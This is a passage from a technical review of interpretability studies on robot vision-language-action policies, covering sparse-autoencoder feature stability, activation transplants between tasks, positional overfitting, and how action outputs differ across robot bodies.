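The features are less stable when the SAE itself changes. Ahmed and colleagues fitted two SAEs to the same OpenVLA activations from different random starts. The two shared 81 to 83 percent of the named features, and 73 percent of the shared features had the same name in both. So about 60 percent of the named features appeared in both SAEs under the same name.

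### Whether the two results conflict

Ahmed and colleagues contrast their result with that of Swann's team, who found that fewer than one in 200 features on OpenVLA were general. The features that Ahmed's team named are no more common. Even if the highest counts of decision features (31) and state features (28) came from the same suite, they would total 59 out of 16,384, or about one in 280. The comparison is rough, because a feature that tracks something outside MIND's list of concepts stays unnamed even if its meaning is stable. But the OpenVLA counts do not support the idea that Swann and colleagues overlooked many general features.

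The two teams also measured different things. Swann and colleagues estimated the share of features that are active across many episodes, while Ahmed and colleagues looked for features whose names still fit in new episodes. A dictionary in which 99 percent of the features are active in only a few episodes can still contain 50 with reliable names, and this seems to be true of OpenVLA.

The same feature could pass one test and fail the other. Nine tasks at eight new starting states make 72 test episodes. Suppose a feature is active just before the gripper closes, but only in one of the nine tasks. It could be active in all eight episodes of that task and cover about a ninth of the closures, which is enough for its name to hold. But with 11 percent coverage and one onset per episode, the LIBERO classifier would class it as memorized. Testing at new starting states can't expose a feature like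 this, so the tenth task matters most for judging whether a feature's meaning is stable. However, that adds only one new task per suite, and in these three suites the ten tasks share a scene.

Named features are far more plentiful in π0.5. Ahmed and colleagues' failure monitor uses 4,425 of them, from three layers of the backbone and three of the action expert. That is about 12 percent of all features in these layers, if each layer had one dictionary. But the names cover only 31 concepts, and a feature could enter the monitor before its name had been tested on new episodes. Directions also get names more easily in this policy. Even random ones got lasting names for 8 to 11 concepts per task, compared with 42 to 53 for the dictionary. The team ran π0.5 on only one task per suite, moving and rotating the objects. These names survived the new arrangements, but the team did not test them on a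 new task.

### What averaging over tokens removes

Ahmed and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to averaging. This is plausible for the backbone, where the average covers about 800 positions, almost all of them image patches, and each word's contribution is divided by about 800. Swann's LIBERO recordings contain only about 20 visual environments, so an SAE trained on such averages can reduce its error considerably by learning to recognise the scene.

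Keeping the words separate didn't solve the problem. Swann and colleagues also trained SAEs on separate word vectors, while still averaging each camera image into one vector. They found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer, often ones most active at words such as "the" and "and". These SAEs were harder to interpret than those trained on averaged vectors. Ahmed and colleagues kept the image patches separate too and used larger dictionaries. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time on the same policy.

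The test in which Grant and colleagues wrote averaged reconstructions back into π0.5 is part of a comparison of five VLAs. They trained SAEs on averages and on separate tokens and measured how often the robot still succeeded with each:

| Policy | Success, separate tokens | Success, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
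| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. The last three policies are smaller models that connect the backbone to the action generator in other ways. No single SAE training method was best for all five policies, and the averaged version worked better on X-VLA even though an average contains less information.

The collapse on π0.5 is weaker support for Ahmed and colleagues than it looks, because it concerns a different kind of average. Grant and colleagues averaged over the positions of an action run, which stand for successive moments of the coming movement, and found that this erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Swann and colleagues averaged over the positions within one time step, which preserved the order of grasp and transport over the episode.

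Whether the policy collapses also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into it. When Grant and colleagues added the averaged reconstruction to the original activation as a residual, instead of replacing the activation, OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed. They report the same for GR00T and X-VLA, although neither had collapsed in the comparison above. Swann and colleagues steered by adding a direction and never replaced an activation with its reconstruction, so damage to the policy from the averaged SAE cannot explain why their robot hovered.

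### Switching a feature off in two tasks

Researchers can also remove a feature in two different tasks and see whether performance drops in both. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, using features they had tied to events in the robot's movement. They found the events without using the SAE, by approximating the gripper's path with the fewest straight segments that kept the error within a set limit. The points where segments meet usually mark moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar moments within each task, then scored every feature by how closely its activation around those moments resembled a spike, a step up or a step down.

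They removed the highest-scoring features one at a time, using

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here h is the activation, z the list of feature strengths, z′ the same list with one strength set to zero, and Dec the SAE's decoder. The formula removes only the chosen feature's contribution and keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture.

In OpenVLA's last layer, removing an event feature cut average success from 68.0 to 48.8 percent. Removing features that were simply very active cut it to about 64 percent, and removing random ones had no clear effect. In the action expert of π0.5, removing one high-scoring feature left success between 0 and 15 percent, depending on the layer. In π0.5's backbone, removing any set of features lowered average success by at most 2.8 points.

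Jin and colleagues chose features by their scores on one task and removed them in that task and in another. Success fell by nearly the same amount in the two tasks, for both OpenVLA and the action expert of π0.5. These features clearly matter in more than one task, but a feature can be necessary in two tasks without meaning the same thing in both. In one example from the action expert, removing a feature made the arm unstable until time ran out, which would cause failure in any task.

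The effects in the backbone may be weak only because its features are redundant. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random features at once from the backbone's first layer, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8 to 8 percent. Grant and colleagues also found weak effects from single features in their five policies, where removing one had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of the combinations of concept and task.

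A list of named features in OpenVLA may leave out much of what the policy needs in order to act. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations of layers 16 and 24 with SAE reconstructions that accounted for at least 99.8 percent of the variance, and the robot almost never succeeded. The dictionary Ahmed and colleagues used at layer 20 left much more of the variance unexplained, about 20 percent on LIBERO-Spatial.

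### Forcing a named feature on

The best evidence for the names MIND gives to features comes from clamping. Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA attempted the tenth task, and measured the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, clamping raised this share from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Clamping other features just as strongly, or adding random vectors of equal size, never raised it by more than eight percentage points.

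Those 14 concepts cover seven different movements, most of them tested in more than one suite. Each suite had its own OpenVLA checkpoint and its own dictionary, so the feature for +x in LIBERO-Spatial and the feature for +x in LIBERO-Goal are separate features. The experiment shows that a feature can keep its effect in a new task from the same suite, but not whether it would keep that effect in another suite. When none of the features named for a movement had kept that name in the new episodes, the team clamped the one that best matched the movement, so not every success came from a feature whose name had held up.

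The two exceptions were both downward movements. Clamping one feature raised the share of downward steps from 34 to 68 percent in LIBERO-Spatial and from 35 to 54 percent in LIBERO-Object. When the team added the directions of all the features named for moving down, the share reached 100 percent in both suites. But for −x in LIBERO-Spatial, adding directions did worse than using a single feature, giving 20 percent instead of 99.

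One explanation is that some quantities don't fit the format of an SAE, where each feature is a single direction with a strength of zero or more. Horizontal movement needs two numbers, and a bowl's position needs three. An SAE has to split such a quantity across several features, such as one for +x and another for −x, or one for each region of the table. Each feature could then have high precision but low recall, and training from a new random start could split the quantity differently. Describing these quantities with several directions at once would work better. Researchers would then have to compare the whole set of directions between tasks to find out whether the meaning is stable, since no single direction has a meaning by itself.

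On π0.5, clamping a direction feature pushed the arm the opposite way. One feature in layer 11 of the action expert was reliably active when the next movement was in the +x direction. Clamping it lowered the share of steps along +x from 36 to 6 percent, while clamping random features gave 48 percent. Another feature tended to be active before −x movements, but its precision was too low for it to be labelled a −x feature. Clamping it raised the share along +x to 100 percent, and the robot failed every attempt at a task it otherwise always completed.

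Ahmed and colleagues traced this to the policy itself. They computed the direction in activation space that most strongly produces a given movement and compared it with the directions that predict the movement. All nine named features they tested pointed slightly against it, at angles of about 95 to 105 degrees, and so did four probes trained on labelled data. They conclude that the name is correct and still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. They are right about the name, because the feature is active when the arm is about to move along +x. But it would be wrong to explain that movement by the feature's activity, since increasing the activity reduces the movement.

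The way π0.5 generates actions suggests a possible cause. At each refinement step, the action expert computes a correction to its current draft of the movement. A feature that tracks how far the draft already goes along +x would be most active when the final movement goes that way. Raising the feature artificially would make the draft appear to go too far, so the expert would correct in the opposite direction. Two observations from the same team's physical robot fit this explanation. At the last refinement step, the movement the expert was about to output accounted for 57 to 59 percent of the variance in its input. At the first step, when the draft is still pure noise, none of the names given to SAE features held up, although those of a few raw coordinates did.

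## Replaying one task's internal activity in another scene

A feature that is active whenever π0.5 reaches for a bowl could represent the bowl or the spot on the table where the bowl stood during training. If the bowl never moved, recordings can't show which one it represents, and Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature can't either. They therefore used activation injection to copy the activity of whole layers from one task into another, and watched where the arm went.

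### The transplant and the override rate

In the main experiment on π0.5, the researchers record the activity of layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at all 50 positions of the action run, during a successful attempt at task A. They then write this recording into an attempt at task B, which has its own scene and instruction. The backbone and the expert's earlier layers process B as usual. In fewer than 5 percent of episodes, B outlasts the recording, and the policy finishes on its own.

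To score an episode, the team compares the robot's movements a with those from ordinary runs of the two tasks. The measure is the cosine between movement vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones:

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

If a case has similarities of 0.80 to A and 0.30 to B, Δ is 0.50 and the case counts for A. If the similarities are 0.62 and 0.60, Δ is 0.02 and the case is excluded as a near-tie. Excluding near-ties can greatly raise the override rate. If 39 cases out of 100 favour A, one favours B and 60 are near-ties, the rate is 39/40, or 97.5 percent, although most cases did not clearly follow A.

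| Policy | Episodes | Override rate, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The figure for π0.5 hardly depends on how near-ties are counted, but X-VLA's does, because 60 percent of its cases are near-ties and almost none of those lean towards A. When Grant and colleagues compared the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the action vectors, X-VLA followed A in 52.8 percent of cases, including near-ties. For GR00T, the change of measure matters more than the ties. Its hand moved more like A than like B in only 6.7 percent of 180 episodes, yet it never completed B, so the transplant stopped it from doing B without reliably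 making it do A.

SmolVLA's 52.1 percent is the average of two experiments, one that overwrote its action expert (78.6 percent) and one that overwrote its backbone (25.6 percent). The π0.5 experiment overwrote the expert, so 78.6 percent is the fairer comparison. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which the expert's layers alternate between attending to the backbone and attending to the action positions. But the intervention on SmolVLA was also weaker. SmolVLA's code bypasses the point where they normally intervene, so they replaced only what each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The architecture may therefore explain less of the gap than they suggest.

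Even a very high override rate doesn't mean the hand reached A's target. In one test on π0.5, shuffling A's recorded steps lowered the rate only from 100 to 87 percent, although a shuffled recording can hardly lead the hand along A's path. Comparing whole paths is more informative. The team did this with dynamic time warping, which matches two paths while allowing for differences in speed. The hand's path was closer to A's than to B's in 87 percent of 338 episodes, but for the long tasks this was true in only 45.8 percent of 24 episodes.

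The choice of tasks also limits what the simulation can show. Of the 1,968 episodes on π0.5, 1,614 came from LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks share one arrangement of objects, so a robot that goes to the old coordinates of A's object will find the object there. These episodes show that the transplant redirects the arm, but determining whether the transplanted activity encodes an object or a place would require moving the object.

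### A real arm and a moved object

Grant and colleagues did this on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without any intervention, the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They recorded two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and transplanted each into the other. Observers classed every attempt as the recorded task, the instructed task or neither. The table shows how often the robot did the recorded task:

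| Condition | Block stacking, under the toy instruction | Toy task, under the stacking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No transplant | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In all eight misses in the second column, the arm first reached for the toy and went off course only after it failed to grip the soft material.

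The team then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres and repeated the transplant 25 times in each direction. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper there, even if the spot was now empty. When two blocks had swapped places, the robot stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. A shift of about a centimetre was enough to spoil the grasp.

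Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a sequence of movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace rather than to the object. In their account, the backbone selects a program based on the scene, and the action expert binds it to coordinates. They think this explains earlier findings that policies fail when objects move slightly. They acknowledge that the positions could instead be relative to the rest of the scene. Shifting the entire simulated world, including the table, would distinguish the two possibilities, but they did not try it.

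### How much of this is playback

π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Nothing after layer 17 uses the cameras or the instruction. Replacing its output at every action position therefore fixes the correction that the expert makes at each refinement step, whatever the earlier layers have computed about scene B.

The ten refinement steps add corrections v₁ to v₁₀, each scaled by a tenth, to the starting noise ε. In the recorded episode this gives

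a_A = ε_A + (v₁ + … + v₁₀)/10

The transplant imposes the same corrections on task B, which starts from different noise:

a = ε_B + (v₁ + … + v₁₀)/10 = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

If the researchers also reuse A's starting noise, the last term becomes zero and the policy outputs exactly A's movement. Grant and colleagues report in an appendix that they confirmed this in simulation, and that they reused the noise on the UR10e because the arm otherwise followed the recording poorly.

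The physical transplant therefore amounts to playing back recorded motor commands. Such playback would close the gripper where the object used to be, so the displaced-object test doesn't show that the internal activity represents workspace coordinates. Playback also almost guarantees the 50 out of 50 result. The simulated runs used fresh noise, which added an error two to four times the size of the movement in the two draws the team measured. These errors probably cancel out for the most part over an episode, so the simulated runs are better described as noisy playback.

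When the team gave the undisturbed policy the instruction for the recorded task and moved the object, the arm reached for the object in its new place. This suggests that during an ordinary attempt, the network recomputes the activity in its last two layers from the current images. Grant and colleagues themselves attribute the "coordinate locking" to the injected program. At least for this robot, this is hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion that the policy's own movements are bound to fixed coordinates. They do mention that after the recording ended, the policy repeated fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions, but they don't report how often.

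Most of the control experiments address other objections. Random activations of the same size produced A's behaviour no more often than chance, in 45.5 percent of 200 simulated episodes, so a large disturbance alone doesn't redirect the robot. We would expect the same result if the transplant only played back recorded movements, since random activations don't encode any. The override stayed at 54 of 54 when the fine-tuning data was cut from 1,693 episodes to 168. This would be informative if the network could do anything other than follow the transplant, but replaying the output works just as well on a policy trained with little data.

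Partial transplants leave the network more influence over the result. The team mixed the recorded activations with the live ones,

h = (1 − α) · h_live + α · h_A

and ran 35 episodes at each of five values of α. The robot followed A in none of them at 0, in 4 at 0.25, in 34 at 0.5 and in all 35 at 0.75 and 1. Its movements resembled A's most closely at 0.5, with an average cosine of 0.71 compared with 0.55 for the full transplant. One plausible reason is that the live half could still remove some of the mismatched noise. The experiment shows that the recorded activity can outweigh the live activity well before it replaces it, but again at the end of the network and with the objects in their usual places.

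Another test replaced only the 20 of layer 17's 1,024 coordinates that best distinguish between tasks. The robot usually still completed task B, as it did when 15 coordinates associated with movement along x, y and z were replaced. Grant and colleagues see this as evidence that goals and movements occupy separate parts of the layer. The simpler reading is that neither small set controls the arm by itself. The result does not show where any coordinates are stored.

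### Transplants earlier in the network

Transplanting activity into an earlier layer would be a better test, because the remaining layers could still adapt the movement to the new scene. On π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrote only layer 16, which lets layer 17 attend to the new images. They report that task B succeeded in 1.3 percent of attempts, but they don't report where the arm went instead.

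The OpenVLA-OFT experiments transplanted activity at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and the last of the model's 32 layers, and at all of them together. The published override rates pool these six conditions. On LIBERO-Goal the pooled rate is 100 percent, so the early transplants must have redirected the robot too, unless they produced only near-ties. But this policy processes images, words and actions in the same stack of layers. If the transplant overwrote every position in a layer, even at layer 0, it would remove all information about the new scene, and the policy has no random noise that could alter the replay. Later layers would still receive information about the new scene only if the transplant was limited to the action positions. The results don't distinguish the two cases.

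The SmolVLA experiment is closer to a real test. Overwriting the feed-forward part of the expert still made the robot follow A in 78.6 percent of episodes. This can't be exact playback, because the attention part of each layer kept running on the new scene. However, none of these earlier or partial transplants included a displaced object, so they don't show whether the surviving influence concerned an object or a location.

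*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) supplies much of what is missing, for the related policy π0. Li recorded the activations at the positions of the instruction's words and averaged them over 20 demonstrations of a task to get the task's "text latent". Li then gave the policy an instruction made of blanks and added the text latent to its activations. This restored the success rate to between 81 and 94 percent, depending on the LIBERO suite. The action expert ran normally throughout, so the policy was generating its movements rather than replaying recorded ones.

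A text latent can also guide the robot through half of a task. Li gradually shifted from one task's latent to another's during an episode, so that the robot picked up an object as in the first task and put it down as in the second. On 20 new combinations of familiar movements, success rose from 9 to 83 percent. In four of these tasks, Li also swapped objects. An orange juice carton stood where the wine bottle had been, and the wine bottle stood within reach, where the cream cheese had been. Given the text latent and word vectors from the task of moving the wine bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old position and took the orange juice. Over the four tasks, this method succeeded in 85 percent of attempts.

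In this case the network received the new images and could have used them. Li concludes that π0 maps an object's name to the place where that object stood in the demonstrations, and calls this spatial overfitting. When the scene changes, the internal state for "wine bottle" still sends the arm to where the bottle stood in the demonstrations. The explanation that the robot "reached for the wine bottle" would therefore be correct in the demonstrated scene but wrong in the new one, even though the internal state is the same.

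### Ordinary policies and moved objects

Li found the same behaviour without changing the network's activations. In the LIBERO-Object suite, the target is either in the centre of the scene or in the top right corner. Given only two instructions, one for each position, four VLAs completed 86 to 99 percent of the suite's tasks, even when the instruction named the wrong object. When Li moved the targets anywhere else, all four policies failed every attempt. The arm still went to the old position, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

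Two larger benchmarks test how common such failures are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test can't detect them, because its tasks differ from the training tasks only by imperceptibly small shifts in object position. They varied the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task and the surroundings. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, and π0.5 reached at most 38 percent. When the shifts were increased gradually, OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. When the target object was removed, the arm still closed its gripper where the object would have been. This matches the UR10e result, but the policy was undisturbed, so it supports the coordinate reading more directly than the transplant does. However, it is an illustrative case, and the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

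Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found smaller losses. Their layout test adds distracting objects, moves the target, or both. For several policies, including π0, the distractors cost little and the moved targets cost much more, which led them to diagnose a positional bias. Mixing the two kinds of change may be one reason why π0 keeps 70.4 percent here after scoring zero in the other benchmark. But objects were not the policies' greatest weakness:

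| Policy | Original | New layout | New starting pose | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |

The drop in performance from a new starting pose suggests that the policy memorised a path rather than learning to steer towards a fixed point in the workspace. A policy that steered towards a fixed point should cope fairly well when the arm starts elsewhere, since the point has not moved. The camera results also show that the policy depends heavily on the images, perhaps because it uses them to locate its own arm. Li found some support for this in π0, which drew mostly on the parts of the image that show the arm and the destination, and less on the object to be grasped.

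π0.5 itself depends on the layout in an irregular way. On one long LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues found 25 consecutive starting arrangements in which it never succeeded, while it managed 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. X-VLA failed in the same 25, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of them. A fixed path that suits most arrangements could produce such a gap, and so could an error in locating objects that affects only some of them.

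Newer results suggest that the problem lies largely in the training data. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 84.6 percent across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for a new policy. Both papers still describe difficulties with rearranged objects. The first reports that its own policy loses 21.3 points under new layouts, and attributes this to an action expert that can't adapt its path well to unfamiliar placements.

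*RageVLA* (2026) changes the demonstrations instead, placing every object at a random position and orientation so that a policy can no longer infer the place from the name. The resulting policy has 0.21 billion parameters, and its success rate falls far more slowly than that of π0.5 as objects move further from their usual places. It uses the object positions it receives as input, since changing them changes its behaviour, even in the original LIBERO scenes.

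This would also explain why Grant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on fewer demonstrations made no difference, since a tenth of LIBERO-Goal contains the same arrangement as the full dataset. The UR10e policy may have reached for the displaced object because people set up its demonstrations by hand and probably didn't put the toy in exactly the same spot each time.

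## Why the same stored number means different things on different robots

In π0, the internal state for "wine bottle" can send the arm to the wrong place after someone moves the bottle. Changing the robot can also change which movement an internal value produces, even if no object has moved. This is easiest to see at the end of the computation, where ordinary software converts the policy's output into a motor command.

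### One token, two movements

Of the seven tokens in an OpenVLA action, three are for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. All seven come from the same 256 vocabulary entries, so one entry can mean a sideways shift in one place and a turn of the wrist in another. The entry also needs a scale. According to *OpenVLA*, the developers took the range of each action dimension in the training data, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and divided it into 256 bins of equal width, numbered 0 to 255. RT-2, an earlier VLA, had used the minimum and maximum, so a few extreme movements could make every bin coarser. If the range runs from a to b, the centre of bin k is

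movement = a + (k + 0.5) · (b − a) / 256

Suppose that robot A moved between −1 and 1 cm per step along some axis in its demonstrations, and robot B between −1 and 5 cm. If each robot has its own range, three of the bins convert as follows:

| Bin | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.67 cm | 0.00 cm |
| 64 | −0.50 cm | +0.51 cm |
| 128 | 0.00 cm | +2.01 cm |

Bin 64 moves the two robots in opposite directions, and the bin that keeps A still moves B by two centimetres.

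*OpenVLA* says the range comes from "the training data" but doesn't specify whether each robot's dataset has its own range. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) state that they normalised each dataset's actions separately before dividing them into bins for RT-1-X and RT-2-X, two policies trained on the collection that OpenVLA's data also come from. The same output therefore converts back differently for different robots. *MolmoAct* (2025) also describes normalising with the quantiles of a dataset. A single range for all robots would avoid the conflict in the table, but a robot that makes only small movements would then use only a few of the 256 bins.

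With separate ranges, a value vector that raises the score of bin 64 pushes robot A backwards and robot B forwards, although its weights and vocabulary label are the same. Fine-tuning on a new robot can also change which action tokens a vector favours. Nothing in the vocabulary entries shows that bins 64 and 65 are almost the same movement. *MolmoAct* points out that bins are ordered but the tokens usually used for them are unrelated, and it uses tokens with similar characters for neighbouring bins to give training a better start.

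Tokens in π0-FAST correspond less directly to distances in centimetres. As *Physical AI* explains, the FAST method converts each dimension of a sequence of movements into frequencies, rounds most of the high-frequency values to zero and compresses the result. One token can therefore represent part of a pattern over time, and converting it into a movement requires the rest of the sequence.

### Frames, commands and grippers

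O'Neill and colleagues pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million episodes on 22 kinds of robot. To train one policy on them, they picked one camera view per dataset and converted every action into seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the robot's hand, or the rates at which these change. They did not align the coordinate frames, and they kept each robot's original control scheme, so they warn that the "same action vector may induce very different motions for different robots".

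For example, an output that converts to 0.3 along x can produce different movements on different robots. If the robot receives absolute positions, its hand moves to a point 30 cm in front of its base, which is backwards if the hand is already 50 cm out. If it receives relative positions, the hand moves forward 30 cm. If the number is a velocity in metres per second and the robot takes ten steps a second, the hand moves forward 3 cm per step. In a laboratory whose x axis points left, all of these movements are sideways.

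A gripper value of 1 can mean fully open on one robot and fully closed on another, so a feature that raises this output could make one robot grasp the bowl and the other drop it. Some policies also encode the gripper differently from the other action dimensions. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025), which builds on OpenVLA, gives it a binary token instead of 256 levels.

Robots also differ in how many numbers they need to specify an action. π0 uses action vectors of one fixed length and fills the unused places with zeros for smaller robots. A coordinate that moves the second arm of a two-armed robot is always zero in data from a one-armed robot. A researcher who studied only the one-armed robot would conclude that the coordinate does nothing.

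OpenVLA's developers reduced the variety by keeping only datasets with a third-person camera and a single arm controlled through the position of its hand. This filter doesn't align the coordinate frames by itself, and even perfectly aligned commands can have different effects. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026) describes how π0 can fail when the scene and task are unchanged but the robot has a softer controller, a delay in its commands or a weaker wrist motor.

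With good alignment, though, outputs can keep their meaning on a new arm. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), the team trained a policy to output hand positions on a six-joint UR3 arm, then ran it on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. Average success over six tasks was 63.9 percent on the UR3 and 62.2 percent on the Flexiv, and no task differed by more than 3.4 points. When a policy outputs hand positions, a separate model of the robot usually works out the joint angles, so the policy doesn't need to represent them. The team also left out the external camera, which probably hid most of the change of arm from the policy. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) says such arrangements leave the problems of changing robots "evaded rather than solved". Evading them still helps someone who wants to explain the robot's movements, because "3 cm to the left" is the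 same output on both arms.

### Giving a shared network information about the body

A policy trained on several robots has to produce different commands for each robot, even in similar scenes. OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, so it has to infer which robot it is controlling from what the camera shows, or from backgrounds and wording that differ between the datasets. Other policies receive this information directly.

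X-VLA uses soft prompts, which are learned vectors that enter the network alongside the image and the words but correspond to no word. Grant and colleagues explain that X-VLA has one set of soft prompts per data source, and that separate output projections convert the shared network's vectors into actions for each domain. Because the prompts are assigned by data source rather than by robot, two laboratories with the same arm could have different soft prompts, which might also encode where the camera stood or how the demonstrators tended to move.

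GR00T gives each kind of robot its own small encoder and decoder. The encoder turns the robot's joint readings into vectors of a common length, the shared network processes them, and the decoder turns the result into commands for that robot. In simplified form, the last step is

a = D_r · h

where h is the shared network's output vector and D_r is the decoder for robot r.

When each robot has its own decoder, the same vector can mean different things on different robots. Suppose h has two coordinates. Robot A's decoder closes the gripper in proportion to the first, and robot B's decoder does so in proportion to the second. The policy can imitate both sets of demonstrations perfectly if the shared network raises the first coordinate whenever A should grasp and the second whenever B should. Steering the first coordinate would then close A's gripper and have no effect on B's. A policy that used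 the first coordinate for both robots would get the same training score, though a network with limited capacity may do better by reusing what it has learned.

### Reordering the units of a layer

Separately trained policies have a further difficulty, which would remain even if the two robots were identical. Consider a layer with three hidden units. Its inputs are the height of the gripper, x₁, and the height of the bowl's rim, x₂, both in centimetres:

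h₁ = [x₁]₊, h₂ = [x₂]₊, h₃ = [x₁ − x₂]₊

The plus sign again sets negative values to zero, so h₃ is the gripper's clearance above the rim. Let the speed at which the arm descends be 0.1·h₁ − 0.2·h₂ + 0.5·h₃. A second policy contains the same three units in a different order, and its output weights are in the new order too. With the gripper at 12 cm and the rim at 8 cm, the policies compute:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
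|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | (12, 8, 4) | (4, 12, 8) |
| Output weights | (0.1, −0.2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.1, −0.2) |
| Descent (cm/s) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Descent with unit 1 fixed at zero | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The policies behave identically for every input, but unit 1 stores the gripper's height in one and the clearance in the other. If a researcher switches off unit 1 in both, the first arm continues down slowly and the second moves up.

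For any layer of this kind, with weights W₁ into the hidden units and W₂ out of them, and any reordering P,

W₂Pᵀ [P W₁x]₊ = W₂ [W₁x]₊

Each feed-forward layer of OpenVLA has 11,008 units, and training from a random start is equally likely to produce them in any order. The residual stream can vary even more, because we can rotate all of its vectors and keep the policy's output the same by changing the weights that read from it and write to it, with some adjustments for normalisation. A finding such as "unit 417 tracks the bowl" therefore applies to one trained policy.

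Unlike separately trained policies, policies fine-tuned from a common ancestor all start with the same units in the same order. Grant and colleagues fed the same images to base OpenVLA and to OpenVLA-OFT and compared their average activations. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Between versions of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on different LIBERO suites, it was still at least 0.973 in the last layer. This suggests that the order survives fine-tuning, as expected. But averages are a weak test, because a large component common to all activations can keep the cosine near 1 while individual units respond differently. All of these policies also controlled the same simulated arm, so the comparison doesn't test whether the order survives a change of robot.

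### What matching can recover

Researchers can often undo a reordering by giving both policies the same inputs and pairing the units whose activations are most strongly correlated. In the example, unit 3 of policy 1 and unit 1 of policy 2 both give the clearance in every scene, so they pair up. This works only if the scenes vary enough. If the rim is always at 8 cm and the gripper is always above it, height and clearance differ by a constant. Both then correlate perfectly with unit 1 of policy 2, so researchers can't tell which is its counterpart.

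For a rotated residual stream, pairing single coordinates isn't enough. Researchers can instead look for the rotation R that brings one set of activations closest to the other:

minimise over R: ‖XR − Y‖²

Each row of X and the same row of Y are the two policies' activations for one input. A feature direction v in the first policy, written as a row, corresponds to vR in the second. If the fit also holds for new inputs, the two policies arrange at least part of their information in the same way. Even a good alignment can't supply a quantity that one of the policies doesn't represent, and the matched direction may still have a different effect on the robot.

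Two robots can't give a policy exactly the same input if the cameras show their arms. Researchers have to decide which situations correspond, such as "gripper 5 cm above the bowl" on both, and this decision partly determines which features appear to be shared. Some body parts also have no counterpart. In *LACE*, Jang, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) aligned images of human hands with images of a four-fingered robot hand and had to leave out the little finger, though they mention that it could equally be mapped to the robot's ring finger.

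Similar shapes can also appear without any common direction. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied how the activations of a policy called MolmoBot change as one physical quantity varies. Distance to the target occupied two almost perpendicular directions, one for the approach and one for the last 15 cm. Wrist orientation formed an open arc, because the joint can't turn all the way round. The same shapes appeared in π0.5 and in a third policy on DROID recordings. This is encouraging for alignment, but the study compared policies, not robot bodies. A different body might even change the shape of the arc, for example into a circle if the wrist can turn without limit.

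An SAE adds another arbitrary numbering. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that training a separate SAE on each policy gives each policy its own set of features, which makes concepts hard to compare between policies. They point to methods that train one dictionary on several models at once, but leave this for future work.

### Testing features on a different body

No published study appears to have taken a named feature or steering vector from one robot arm and tested it on another arm in the same scene, though two experiments come close.

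Jang and colleagues tested DINOv3, a pretrained vision network from the same family as one of the two in OpenVLA. They collected 100 images of human hands and 100 of a robot hand, with labels for parts such as the tip of the thumb. For each labelled part in one image, they searched a second image for the patch with the most similar activation, then measured how far it was from the correct part:

| Pair of images | Average error | Similarity of matching parts |
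|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 34.9 pixels | 0.68 |
| Robot and robot | 23.0 pixels | 0.82 |
| Human and robot | 87.0 pixels | 0.47 |

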